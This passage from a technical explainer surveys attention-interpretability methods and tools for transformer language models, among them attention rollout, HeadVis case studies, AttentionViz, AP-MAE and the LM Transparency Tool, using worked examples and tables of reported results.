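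For a two-layer example, suppose that every token of "cats chase mice" attends only to the previous token in both layers, and "cats" attends to itself. After adding the identity matrix, both layers have the same matrix, and the rollout is its product with itself:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

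The last row, for "mice", has a share of 0.25 from "cats", although "mice" doesn't attend to "cats" in either layer. The information moves from "cats" to "chase" in layer 1 and from "chase" to "mice" in layer 2, with a share of 0.5 at each step. The share from "chase" is twice as large because its information can take two paths, moving to "mice" in layer 1 and staying there, or moving in layer 2.

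### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, uses the same matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe, and calculates the most that could flow between a token in a later layer and an input token. A single path can carry only as much as its smallest weight. For example, a path with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and a path with weights of 0.3 and 0.3 both have a product of 0.09, so rollout treats them alike. In attention flow, their strengths are 0.1 and 0.3.

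For "mice" in the example above, the flows are 0.5 from "cats", 1 from "chase" and 0.5 from "mice". They don't sum to 1 because the method calculates each one separately.

Attention flow is poorly suited to long texts. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, while that of rollout grows with the square. By that estimate, attention flow would take about four million times as long on the Wikipedia article as on a text of 50 tokens.

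### Tests against ablation and gradients

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small encoder, with 6 layers of 8 heads, that they trained to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should be singular to agree with "key". The model was right 96% of the time.

They compared attention with two other estimates of each token's importance. One was a form of ablation called blank-out, which replaces a token with an "unknown" marker and measures the change in the probability of the correct answer. The other was the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's vector. They also compared attention with gradients in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on a sentiment task. The average rank correlations were:

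| Comparison | Raw attention, first layer | Raw attention, last layer | Rollout, last layer | Flow, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb model, blank-out | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Verb model, gradients | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, gradients | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

In the verb model, rollout and flow agree with blank-out much better than the last layer's raw attention does. However, the first layer's raw attention agrees with it almost as well, without tracing through the layers. In DistilBERT, all the correlations are close to zero. The verb results come from 2,000 sentences and the DistilBERT results from only 100, but the contrast suggests that success on a small model with one clear clue per sentence doesn't carry over to ordinary pretrained models. Neither test involved long documents.

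### What rollout leaves out

Rollout includes only attention weights and a fixed residual share. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (Biccari, Huang and Zuazua, 2026) lists the value and output projections, normalisation (which rescales the vectors) and the feed-forward networks as missing. A token with a large weight therefore scores highly even if its value vector is tiny. Feed-forward networks can strengthen or remove the information that attention has added, but rollout treats that information as unchanged. Averaged weights and ISA scores omit the same components.

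Rollout also doesn't depend on which answer the user wants to explain. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) makes this point about classes in image models. In a language model, the rollout would likewise be the same for the most likely next token and the second most likely.

The equal split between attention and the residual connection is another weak point. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) cite evidence in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* that attention has little influence in BERT compared with the residual connection. Their method, ALTI, calculates the vector that each token contributes to an attention block's output, taking into account value vectors, the residual connection and normalisation. The closer this vector is to the block's whole output, the higher the token's score. ALTI then multiplies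 the layers' score matrices, as rollout does.

Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the model's answer fell. They also checked whether those tokens alone were enough to preserve the answer. ALTI did better than rollout and several gradient methods for all three encoders and all four datasets they tried. The differences were small for short sentences but clear for longer reviews, so the corrections seem to matter most for longer texts, which most need a summary. *GlobEnc* (2022) also found that scores were more accurate when they included vector sizes, residual connections and normalisation than when they left some of these out. Neither method models the calculations inside the feed-forward network.

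Abnar and Zuidema tested only encoders and warned that in decoders, which generate text, both methods would favour early tokens because of the causal mask. They suggested correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) argues that the bias towards early tokens grows with depth. This happens in the "cats chase mice" example, where the share that "mice" gets from "cats" rises from zero with one layer to 0.25 with two, 0.5 with three and over 0.99 with twelve, although every layer attends only to the previous token and the meaning of the words plays no part.

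Real models don't depend on the first token to this extent. In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) compared rollout with the measured influence of tokens at each position, in 30 combinations of pretrained language models and datasets. The mismatch was how far influence would have to move along the text to turn one profile into the other. It averaged 0.62 for rollout without a residual connection, and giving the residual connection its usual one-half share was about as bad. Estimating the share separately for each layer cut the mismatch to 0.09. These results are averages over many texts, so they don't establish that the improved rollout finds the right words in a particular document.

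The rows of a rollout can also converge towards a single shared profile with depth. Biccari and colleagues found this in transformers that predict a person's age from blood chemistry and other measurements, with one token for each variable. They stress that a shared profile is not in itself evidence that the model has learned anything. A simple check is to compare the rows for several unrelated tokens. If they all highlight the same words, the picture is of little use for understanding any one token.

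## One attention head across many texts

A picture of one text shows what a head does with that text, but the same head may behave differently on another. In a text with line breaks, one head in an early layer of Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 attends from one newline to an earlier newline, which can be dozens of tokens away, and helps the model work out how long the line is. The same head attends from "776" to "1" when the model splits the year 1776 into those two tokens, and from "ability" to "interpret" when it splits "interpretability". Someone who tried the head only on a few examples like these last two might label it a previous-token head.

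*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found these behaviours by looking at the head on many texts. Heads with several unrelated roles are called polysemantic, and they seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines every head in GPT-2 small and estimates that at least 90% are polysemantic, though the exact figure depends on the researchers' judgement of which roles count as unrelated.

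Some heads nevertheless have one main role. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that a single mechanism accounts for at least 76.9% of what head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small does on ordinary training text. When the model is about to repeat an earlier word, such as "love", the head attends back to that word and lowers its score, which can help the right word, such as "war", score highest. The two findings are compatible, because a head with one main role can still have others.

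A handful of texts is unlikely to reveal the head's rarer roles. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of texts, ten random texts have only about a 10% chance of including it, and a user needs about 300 texts for a 95% chance. Ranking texts by the head's strongest weight, as Vig and Belinkov did for GPT-2, finds strong behaviours faster. But the top-ranked texts give little indication of how often a behaviour occurs, and they can omit behaviours with moderate weights.

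### AttentionViz: queries and keys in one map

AttentionViz, a web tool from Harvard, draws the queries and keys of many sentences as points in a single scatter plot for each head. Attention depends on how well queries match keys, so the shape of the plot can reveal what a head responds to in general. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, build the plot in four steps:

1. Run the model on 200 sentences and collect each token's query and key for the head. This gives about 10,000 points.
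2. Shift all the keys by the same vector so that queries and keys have the same centre.
3. Multiply the queries by a number $c$ and divide the keys by it.
4. Reduce the 64 entries of each vector to two or three coordinates.

Neither the shift nor the scaling changes the attention weights. For a query $x$, keys $y_1, \dots, y_N$ and any vector $v$,

$$\mathrm{softmax}_j(x \cdot y_j) = \mathrm{softmax}_j(x \cdot (y_j + v))$$

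because the shift adds the same amount, $x \cdot v$, to every score in the row, which the softmax ignores. The scaling has no effect because $c$ cancels out when the program multiplies queries by keys.

A small example shows why the shift is useful. The query is (1, 1), and the keys of tokens A and B are (3, 1) and (2, 1). The dot products are 4 and 3, so A gets more attention, although B's key is closer to the query. Adding (−2, 0) to both keys moves them to (1, 1) and (0, 1). The dot products are now 2 and 1, so their difference is unchanged, but A's key now lies on the query, closer than B's.

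Yeh and colleagues noticed that many heads in GPT-2 have short queries and long keys. Without the scaling, the queries would appear in the plot as a tiny cluster inside a loose cloud of keys. They choose the $c$ that makes closeness match the dot product as well as possible, giving more weight to pairs that are already close.

### What distance means in AttentionViz

After these adjustments, closer pairs usually have higher dot products, though the relationship is weaker in GPT-2 than in BERT. Averaged across each model's heads, the rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.938 for BERT and −0.792 for GPT-2, where −1 would mean that closer pairs always have higher dot products.

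Distance is an imperfect guide to attention partly because Yeh and colleagues use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The keys (1, 1) and (2, 2) are equally close to any query, but the second has twice the dot product with it.

The correlations also appear to describe the vectors before the last step, which adds its own distortions. AttentionViz offers three methods for this step. PCA (principal component analysis) keeps the directions in which the points vary most and discards the rest. The other two, t-SNE and UMAP, are designed to keep neighbours together, so the distance between two far-apart clusters may mean very little.

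Even if distances on the map were reliable, they would not be attention weights. The map mixes sentences, so a query may sit next to a key from a different sentence, which the model never compares it with. In GPT-2, the causal mask also rules out keys that come later in the same sentence. A weight also depends on the other scores in its row, so a close pair can have a low weight if another key is closer. The user can check by clicking on a point, which opens a BertViz-style line drawing of that sentence.

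### What AttentionViz revealed

The first screen shows the plots of all heads in a grid. Several heads in layer 3 of BERT have spiral plots. In one of them, head 9, token positions increase from the outside of the spiral to the inside, and the line drawing confirms that each token attends to the next one. Plots made up of many small clumps also came from heads whose attention depends on position. In heads where queries and keys overlap, tokens mostly attend to themselves and to other copies of the same word.

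These shapes stayed much the same across datasets, which suggests that they depend on the heads and not on particular sentences. The one exception was that some later heads in BERT produced layered bands only when the texts were pairs of sentences from a test of logical entailment. These heads attended most to the start, middle and end of the text, so they may be locating the boundary between the two sentences. A user who plotted only ordinary sentences would have missed this pattern.

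AttentionViz covers BERT, GPT-2 small and two versions of ViT, an image model. Yeh and colleagues say users can add other models, but preparing one text dataset took about three hours on an A100, a data-centre GPU. AttentionViz leaves out value vectors, so its plots don't show what information a head moves.

The team interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building the tool and later showed it to four people, including two of the original five. Several considered the grid of all heads the most novel and valuable part. One liked the geometric shapes but distrusted the projections, asking, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Another feared that so many heads and features would overwhelm users, and a third wanted a quicker way to label heads. These feedback sessions consisted of a demonstration and a discussion, so they recorded opinions but didn't measure whether the tool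 helps people understand heads better.

### Why heads are harder to display than neurons

HeadVis, which Anthropic published in May 2026, collects examples of one head's behaviour from a large dataset. Researchers already had similar displays for neurons, the single units of a feed-forward network, but Luger and colleagues give three reasons why heads are harder to display this way.

A neuron has one value per token, so a tool can colour each token of a text by that value. An attention head has a weight for each pair of tokens, so a text of 100 tokens gives 5,050 weights even with a causal mask, compared with 100 values for a neuron.

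An attention head performs two separate calculations, so a tool has to display both. The query-key (QK) circuit determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it copies from there to the attending token.

A neuron always adds the same vector to the token, scaled by different amounts, whereas a head can write in many directions, depending on the information at the attended token. Luger and colleagues call this property of heads "high rank". Because of it, a few numbers or a short list of top examples may not be enough to describe a head.

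### How HeadVis selects and displays examples

The user first chooses a head from a scatter plot with one point per head. Each axis can show the head's layer or one of several scores, such as how much it attends to the previous token or how widely it spreads its attention. Heads at the extremes are often the easiest to interpret.

HeadVis computes its induction score on ordinary text instead of repeated random tokens. A high score therefore shows that the head performs induction on the kind of text in the dataset, but a low score may just mean that the head matches something other than identical tokens.

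HeadVis sorts the texts for each head by the largest attention weight they contain and takes examples from different levels. Anthropic's *headvis* code on GitHub uses ten intervals, with the highest weights in interval 10. Users can therefore check whether the behaviour in the top examples also appears in weaker ones. Because only the largest weight counts, a text with one strong link can fall in the same interval as a text with fifty.

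HeadVis shows an attention pattern on a line of text by giving each token one colour, based on the largest weight it gives to any position, including its own. Hovering over a token shows where its attention goes, and pressing a key switches the colours to the largest weight each token receives. The published code ignores the first row and column of the attention matrix, which prevents a first-token sink from colouring the whole text. In "cats chase mice", this would remove the weight of 0.67 from "mice" to "cats" and colour "mice" by its 0.24 on "chase". Losing these weights matters less if the text begins with a special marker instead of a word.

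The other displays summarise the head or examine a single link:

| Display | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Top tokens | Which tokens give or receive the most attention on average |
| Distances | How far apart the attending and attended tokens are |
| PCA plots | Whether the head's queries, keys and outputs form separate groups |
| QK attribution | Which properties of two tokens produce the score between them |
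| OV attribution | Which properties of the attended token produce what the head writes |

For its PCA plots, HeadVis selects the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest output. Separate groups in a plot suggest separate behaviours. Luger and colleagues treat these groups as a source of hypotheses, because groups can differ in ways that don't affect the attention score, and PCA can miss differences that do.

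### Splitting a link into features

QK and OV attribution use features, which are directions in the language model's vectors that represent recognisable properties, such as "this token ends a line". A separate model learns these features from the language model's activity. For Claude Haiku 3.5, Anthropic used 10 million of them.

If a token's vector is roughly a sum of features, the score between two tokens is roughly a sum over pairs of features. Leaving out normalisation and position information, this gives

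$$s_{i,j} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\, (W_Q u_a) \cdot (W_K u_b)$$

Here $s_{i,j}$ is the scaled score between tokens $i$ and $j$, $f_a(i)$ is the strength of feature $a$ at token $i$, and $u_a$ is the feature's vector. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ turn a token's vector into its query and key. HeadVis lists the pairs with the largest contributions. BertViz's neuron view also breaks a score into parts, but those parts are numbered entries of two vectors, and the entries have no obvious meaning.

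OV attribution does the same for the head's output, pairing a feature at the attended token with a feature the head writes to the attending token.

### A head that matches rhymes

The first of the four case studies is about induction. In Claude Haiku 3.5, early induction heads often match the current token to an exact earlier copy, while those in middle layers allow looser matches. Luger and colleagues found heads that match words across languages, match opposites, and match the first items of two lists.

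One head uses rhyme to predict line breaks. In a poem, it attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" hasn't appeared before. QK attribution pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. OV attribution pairs "the current token is a line break" with "say a line break". The head copies just as an ordinary induction head does, but it finds the place to copy from by matching similar sounds instead of identical tokens. An attention picture would show the link between "gleam" and the line break, but a reader would have to guess that sound was the reason.

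### Three behaviours in one head

The second case study covers the head that handles years, split words and newlines. Anthropic's researchers already knew that it measures line width, and they found the other two behaviours while browsing examples in HeadVis. The behaviours form separate groups in all three PCA plots, and few of the examples the researchers looked at fell outside these behaviours. Luger and colleagues are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic. A stronger test would be to build three heads with one behaviour each and check that together they reproduce the original, but nobody has done this for this head.

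When the team put each year from 1000 to 1999 into the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the examples nor the attributions had revealed this limit. The tokenizer splits all these years in the same way, and QK attribution pairs "the current token is 1" with the three digits that follow, which suggests that the head responds to the whole range. The test was easy to run because only the number in the sentence changed.

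### A head that looked specialised

Earlier work had studied the third head on multiple-choice questions, where it attends to the correct answer and copies its label. None of its top examples in the general dataset are multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in ordinary text, so the head would be of little use if it did nothing else.

This time the PCA plots show one continuous cloud, and the attention patterns give only a vague idea of what the head does. The attributions are more helpful, showing that in a multiple-choice question, a sentiment task and a dialogue, the head attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it. The features differ in each case, so this could be one behaviour or many with a similar structure.

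Luger and colleagues passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content. These features are almost unrelated in the model's own vectors, but the key matrix maps them close together. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features that best match a year feature are all about years.

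The best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single, general behaviour, but only a handful of examples have been checked. The behaviour also lacks a description precise enough to test. "Copies relevant content" would fit almost any example, so it would be hard to recognise a text that contradicts it.

### A head that picks the odd one out

The fourth head mostly attends between places, with some names of people and teams. In one of its puzzling examples, "Knicks" attends to "Kidd" but "Nets" does not, even though the basketball player Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. The team suspected that the head tends not to link things that belong together and wrote sentences to test this. "Madrid" attended to Messi rather than Modrić, who had played for Real Madrid.

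They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. A head with no preference would do this about 20% of the time.

The head does this through its queries and keys. Luger and colleagues measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. A country's query had an average similarity of −0.47 to the keys of its own cities and 0.01 to those of other cities. In the model's own vectors, a country and its cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head reverses the sign.

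One example was still unexplained. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attended with a weight of 0.87 to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. QK attribution showed a Zambian feature at "a". HeadVis showed that an earlier head attends from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity mentioned earlier in the text, and writes Zambian features at "a". The later head responded to those features. A picture of the later head alone could not reveal this, because the information at "a" had nothing to do with the word itself.

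Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" lowered the weight from 0.87 to 0.08, as the explanation predicts. With 51 other African countries, the median was 0.27, well above the Zambia result but still far below 0.87, so something about Ivory Coast in particular must account for much of the original weight. Luger and colleagues say that they have probably isolated only part of what the head does, and that many of its examples don't clearly fit the explanation.

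The four case studies change the input and observe each head's attention. They don't remove the heads to see how the model's answers change, so they show more about what the heads respond to than about how much the model depends on them.

### What outsiders can do with HeadVis

Anyone can browse two online demonstrations without writing code. One contains a selection of heads from Claude Haiku 3.5, with stored attributions for a few of the examples above. Claude Haiku 3.5 is closed, so outsiders can see only the examples Anthropic has published. The other demonstration contains every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google.

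In June 2026, the interpretability website Neuronpedia added HeadVis for 37 models, covering more than 36,000 heads (Lin and Chanin, 2026, *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*). Users can rank a model's heads by a score, link to a single head and download the data. Lin and Chanin used the induction score to find a head in Qwen3.5-0.8B that continues the repeated name of a beetle, "Glenea anticepunctata".

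All of Neuronpedia's examples come from one text collection, pile-uncopyrighted. This makes heads easier to compare across models, but it brings back the sampling problem in a milder form. For example, the site includes Gemma-3-27B-IT, a model trained to follow instructions. A head active mainly in conversations with an assistant may look idle or have a different role in this collection.

To study another model or dataset, users need the code. Anthropic has released the web interface, but the programs that collect the data and answer live requests are only outlines with precise instructions. Users have to complete them for their own model, and Anthropic suggests giving this job to Claude. The work required depends on the function:

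| Function | What the user needs |
|---|---|
| Scores and example texts | The model's attention weights |
| PCA plots | Queries, keys, values and outputs as well |
| Typing in a new text | A running model and a completed server program |
| QK and OV attribution | A trained set of features for the model |

Anthropic left out the function that ranks all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens, which the team had used to find the earlier head in the Zambia example. Users can calculate this ranking themselves from the weights. The company says it doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions.

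To keep files small, the instructions tell users to store only the largest weights in each row or those above a threshold. An empty position may therefore have a small weight that the program left out, and the stored weights in a row may sum to less than 1.

### Limits of studying heads one at a time

Luger and colleagues examined one pair of tokens at a time. A head may follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is there, otherwise to B" by giving A a higher score than B. An attribution for B alone can't reveal this rule, because B's weight is large due to A's absence. They also want the tool adapted for long texts, since researchers have studied heads that attend over long distances less than others.

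More fundamentally, a head may not be the right thing to study. The line-width head would be easier to understand as three units. One behaviour may also be spread over several heads that look meaningless individually, but Luger and colleagues know of no confirmed example in a real language model.

Several methods try to find better units. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* trains sparse autoencoders, which break vectors into a few active features, on the combined output of a layer's heads. It finds features for nearby context, distant context and induction. These features can separate the roles of a polysemantic head, because the head writes something different for each role. However, each feature writes in only one direction, so a general behaviour such as copying any word splits into many features, one for each kind of content. For a head like the answer-selection head, this could hide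 what its many cases have in common.

### Comparing stored patterns with pattern-lens

HeadVis selects examples for one head. *pattern-lens*, a Python package, lets the user choose the texts and compares their attention patterns across heads, layers and models. It works with models that TransformerLens supports.

To use *pattern-lens*, the user runs three commands. The first processes a file of texts and saves every attention pattern, the second turns each pattern into one or more figures, and the third opens a web page for selecting figures. According to its project page, the tool can show figures from different models, heads and texts together or open a single pattern. Since everything is already on disk, the user can switch to another head without running the model again.

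The package doesn't pick out interesting patterns, and running a thousand texts through the 144 heads of GPT-2 small gives 144,000 of them, far too many to look through. Users can add their own functions. The documentation's example plots the singular values of each pattern, which indicate how many independent components it contains. If every token attends only to the first one, all rows are the same and only one singular value is nonzero. An ideal previous-token head on ten tokens has nine nonzero singular values. The plot makes these two heads easy to tell apart, but it can't show which tokens receive the attention, because reordering a pattern's columns leaves its singular values unchanged.

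Two models may split the same text into different tokens, in which case row 12 stands for one word in the first model and another in the second. Readers can still compare the overall shapes of the two attention maps, but not individual cells.

*Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models*, a related project, places similar heads near each other on a map. It uses a set of hand-chosen measurements to turn each attention pattern into a point, so a head run on many texts becomes a cloud of points. It then measures the distances between the clouds. Heads that are close on the map may not do similar work, because heads with the same pattern can write different information.

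### Automated pattern discovery with AP-MAE

Katzy and colleagues let a model, AP-MAE, learn the measurements itself. It treats attention patterns as greyscale images, each covering 256 tokens. They divide the part of each image below the causal mask into 36 squares, hide half of them, and train AP-MAE to reconstruct the hidden squares from the rest. To do this well, it has to recognise regular structures such as stripes and columns.

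They trained one AP-MAE for each of the three StarCoder2 models, using 72 million patterns and less than 100 hours of GPU time. The patterns came from Java files, and only from cases where StarCoder2 had predicted the missing code correctly, to avoid unusual patterns that might disrupt the training.

An attention pattern has the same format in every model, so an AP-MAE trained on one can also process patterns from another. The reconstruction errors, in thousandths, were:

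| AP-MAE trained on | Tested on 3B | Tested on 7B | Tested on 15B |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 7.07 | 7.78 | 9.53 |
| StarCoder2 7B | 7.55 | 7.17 | 9.29 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 9.57 | 10.05 | 7.59 |

Katzy and colleagues describe the loss from switching models as minor, which is true between the two smaller models. But the version trained on the 15B model has about 40% higher error on the 7B model than the 7B model's own version. All three models belong to the same family, so the results don't show how well AP-MAE would work on Llama or Gemma.

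### From patterns to groups

The researchers then collected patterns from ten code-completion tasks, such as predicting a variable name, a number or the end of a line, and from random tokens as a control. With 10,000 samples from each task and from the control, each head had 110,000 patterns. AP-MAE summarised each pattern as a list of 512 numbers, and a clustering program sorted each head's patterns into groups.

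Most heads in the 3B model had only a few groups. Many heads in the 7B model had more, especially in later layers, and the 15B model had fewer of these varied heads than the 7B model. A head with many groups is a good candidate for having several roles, but the number of groups isn't a count of roles. AP-MAE put similar square shapes of different sizes into different groups, so one behaviour can appear as several. Two behaviours with similar shapes could also end up in the same group, because AP-MAE's input includes the attention weights but not the words.

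To test whether the groups are informative, Katzy and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from them whether StarCoder2's answer was correct. It was right in 55% to 70% of cases, depending on the task, and did best on line endings with the 15B model. Half of the samples came from correct answers, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was only 55% to 60% for variable names and text strings, so the patterns for those tasks contain little usable information about correctness. A few heads accounted for most of the classifier's success, and they differed from task to task.

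### Tests by removing heads

Katzy and colleagues also tested these heads with an ablation, setting the output of selected heads to zero. For each task, they used 1,000 predictions that StarCoder2 had got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Removing a few of the heads most important to the classifier corrected more predictions than it made wrong. The largest net gain was 271 predictions, for line endings in the 15B model. The largest for text strings was 112, in the 3B model.

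They report an accuracy gain of up to 13.6%, which matches 271 out of 2,000. This probably overstates the benefit in normal use, because they chose the samples so that half of the original answers were wrong. A model that is usually right has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to lose. They also tried removing many different numbers of heads, and the figure is the best result, so it may partly reflect chance.

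Removing too many heads had the opposite effect. In the 3B model, which has 720 heads, removing 200 heads whose patterns the classifier associated with correct answers, or 100 that it associated with wrong ones, made every originally correct answer in text-string completion wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. Removing heads at random led to a more gradual decline, which suggests that the classifier did identify heads that matter to the model.

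The experiment did not identify which heads help and which do harm. Removing a few heads associated with correct answers improved the results, and so did removing those associated with errors. Katzy and colleagues suspect that several groups of components compete to produce an answer and that removing some of them settles the competition, but they say this needs more research. Setting a head to zero also removes its entire output, so the experiment can't show that the head's attention pattern caused the change.

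## Tools that connect attention to the model's output

Katzy and colleagues had to run a separate experiment to find out whether the heads they had selected affected StarCoder2's answers. Some tools partly connect attention to the output themselves. They show attention next to an estimate of what influenced the output, or let the user change something inside the model and see whether the answer changes.

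### Similar contexts and input importance

exBERT, a web tool from 2019, draws attention as lines and adds a search for similar contexts. The user selects a token, and exBERT looks through an annotated collection of texts for tokens with similar vectors. If the user selects "bank" in a sentence about a river and most of the matches also concern rivers, the vector probably contains that sense of the word. The search can also use the output of selected heads, which gives a rough idea of what those heads contribute.

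*Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of explanation methods, lists exBERT and BertViz as attention-based methods for explaining individual predictions of BERT. That description somewhat overstates what exBERT's search explains. The similar vectors it finds indicate what information a position contains, but the model may not have used that information for its prediction.

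The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), which Google researchers introduced in 2020, and Ecco, a notebook library from 2021, estimate how much each input token influenced the output. Many of their methods use the gradient, which has one number for each entry of a token's vector. LIT can score a token by the size of its gradient, or by multiplying the gradient and the vector entry by entry and adding the products. These scores can disagree. If a token has the vector (2, 1) and the gradient (0.5, −1), the first method gives it a score of 1.12, but the second gives it 0 because the products, 1 and −1, cancel.

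Unlike attention weights, these scores depend on the whole calculation between input and output, including value vectors and feed-forward networks, but they don't show which heads carried the information. LIT also lets the user test directly whether a word matters by editing the text and comparing the new prediction with the old one.

All three tools predate version 5 of Transformers, and it is unclear whether their developers have updated them for it. Anyone who wants to use them with a recent model should first try them on a small one.

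### The LM Transparency Tool

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that traces one predicted token back through the model. The tool treats the model's calculation as a graph. Each node is the vector of one token at one stage, with two stages per layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. The edges are the operations that connect these vectors. The tool starts at the top, above the token that produced the prediction, and works downwards. At each step it keeps only the edges whose contribution exceeds a threshold, which the user can change. This leaves a much smaller graph of the routes that mattered most for the prediction.

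The importance scores are based on ALTI, so a vector scores highly if it is close to the sum it helps to form. With $t_k$ for one of the vectors that add up at a node and $y$ for their sum, its importance is

$$I_k = \frac{\max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - t_k\|_1)}{\sum_m \max(0,\ \|y\|_1 - \|y - t_m\|_1)}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of a vector's entries without their signs. For example, three vectors might add up to a new vector of (4, 2) for "mice", for which $\|y\|_1$ is 6:

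| Part | Vector | Distance from the sum | 6 minus distance | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier vector of "mice" | (1, 3) | 4 | 2 | 0.33 |
| Head A, from "cats" | (4, 0) | 2 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Head B, from "chase" | (−1, −1) | 8 | −2 | 0 |

Head B gets a score of 0, although the sum would be (5, 3) without it. This is a weakness of the method, because a head that removes information can look unimportant even if the prediction depends on it.

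Clicking on an attention edge shows the head most responsible for it. The tool then displays one map of the head's attention weights and another of its contributions. Each row of attention weights sums to 1 for every head, but a row of contributions sums to the head's importance for that token. A head that sends nearly all its attention to a sink and adds almost nothing to the vector would have a strong column in the attention map and an almost empty contribution map.

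For a feed-forward network, the tool lists the neurons that contributed most to the result, which aren't necessarily the most active ones. It can also use the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a vector from an earlier layer to show which tokens would score highest if the calculation stopped there. Applying the same step to the update from a single head or neuron shows which tokens that component promotes or suppresses.

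In one example, the small model OPT-125m is given a text that says a war began in 1732, and it completes the year the war ended. The feed-forward network in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. An attention map could show that the model drew on "1732", but not this step, because the step takes place outside attention.

### How much faster than patching?

Tufanov and colleagues say their tool is 100 times faster than typical methods based on activation patching. They take this figure from earlier work by Ferrando and Voita, who developed the method for extracting the graph. They report no timings for the tool itself.

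The LM Transparency Tool runs the model only once and calculates all its scores from the stored vectors. Patching replaces one component's activity and runs the model again to see what changes, so it needs a separate run for every component. In a text of ten tokens, GPT-2 small has 55 permitted pairs of tokens and 144 heads, which makes 7,920 connections to test.

The advantage is smaller over patching methods that need fewer runs. Patching whole heads instead of individual connections would take only 144 runs, and researchers can also use gradients to approximate patching results in a few runs. The evidence also differs, because the tool estimates contributions without changing anything, whereas patching tests what happens after a change. A sensible compromise is to use the graph to choose a few heads and patch only those.

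The tool is a web application that runs on the user's own machine or a server, using a CPU or a GPU. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 by default. Users can add any other model that TransformerLens supports by putting its name in a configuration file, but models that TransformerLens doesn't support need additional code. Tufanov and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion parameters and warn that models too large for one machine might not work. They suggest using the tool to find components that amplify bias or to check whether a model calculates an answer or has memorised it, but they do not test how well it does either.

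### InTraVisTo

InTraVisTo, from the Polytechnic University of Milan and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, also shows internal states and routes for a prediction, and it lets the user edit them. Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025) designed it for people who don't program. The user selects a model, enters a prompt and gets two pictures.

The first is a heat map with a column for each token position and a row for each layer. Each cell shows the word that best matches the vector at that point, and a darker cell means a higher probability for that word, not a higher attention weight. The word at the bottom of a column is usually the input token, and the word at the top is the model's prediction for the next token.

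To turn vectors into words, the tool needs a decoder, a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. Models such as Mistral and Llama use different matrices for reading and writing tokens. The reading matrix works better for early layers and the writing matrix for late ones, so InTraVisTo mixes them by depth:

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right) W_{\text{in}} + \frac{l}{L}\, W_{\text{out}}$$

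Here $l$ is the layer and $L$ is the number of layers. At layer 8 of 32, the mixture is three quarters reading matrix and one quarter writing matrix. The displayed word depends on the choice of decoder, so users should check whether a surprising word also appears with another of the several decoders the tool offers.

The second picture is a flow diagram in which wider bands show more influence. InTraVisTo starts with the final prediction and divides its flow among the components below in proportion to the lengths of their vectors. If the vector of "mice" has length 8 before attention and the attention layer adds a vector of length 2, attention receives 2/(2 + 8), or 20%, of the flow. The tool then divides this 20% among the tokens by their attention weights, averaged over all heads. With average weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, "cats" receives 13.4% of the flow, "chase" 4.8% and "mice" 1.8%.

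These averages have the same problems as averaged heat maps. An attention sink receives a wide band even if its value vectors are tiny. The LM Transparency Tool avoids this by measuring what each head adds. InTraVisTo also uses vector lengths and ignores direction, so an update that cancels part of a vector counts as much as one that strengthens it.

### Editing a hidden state

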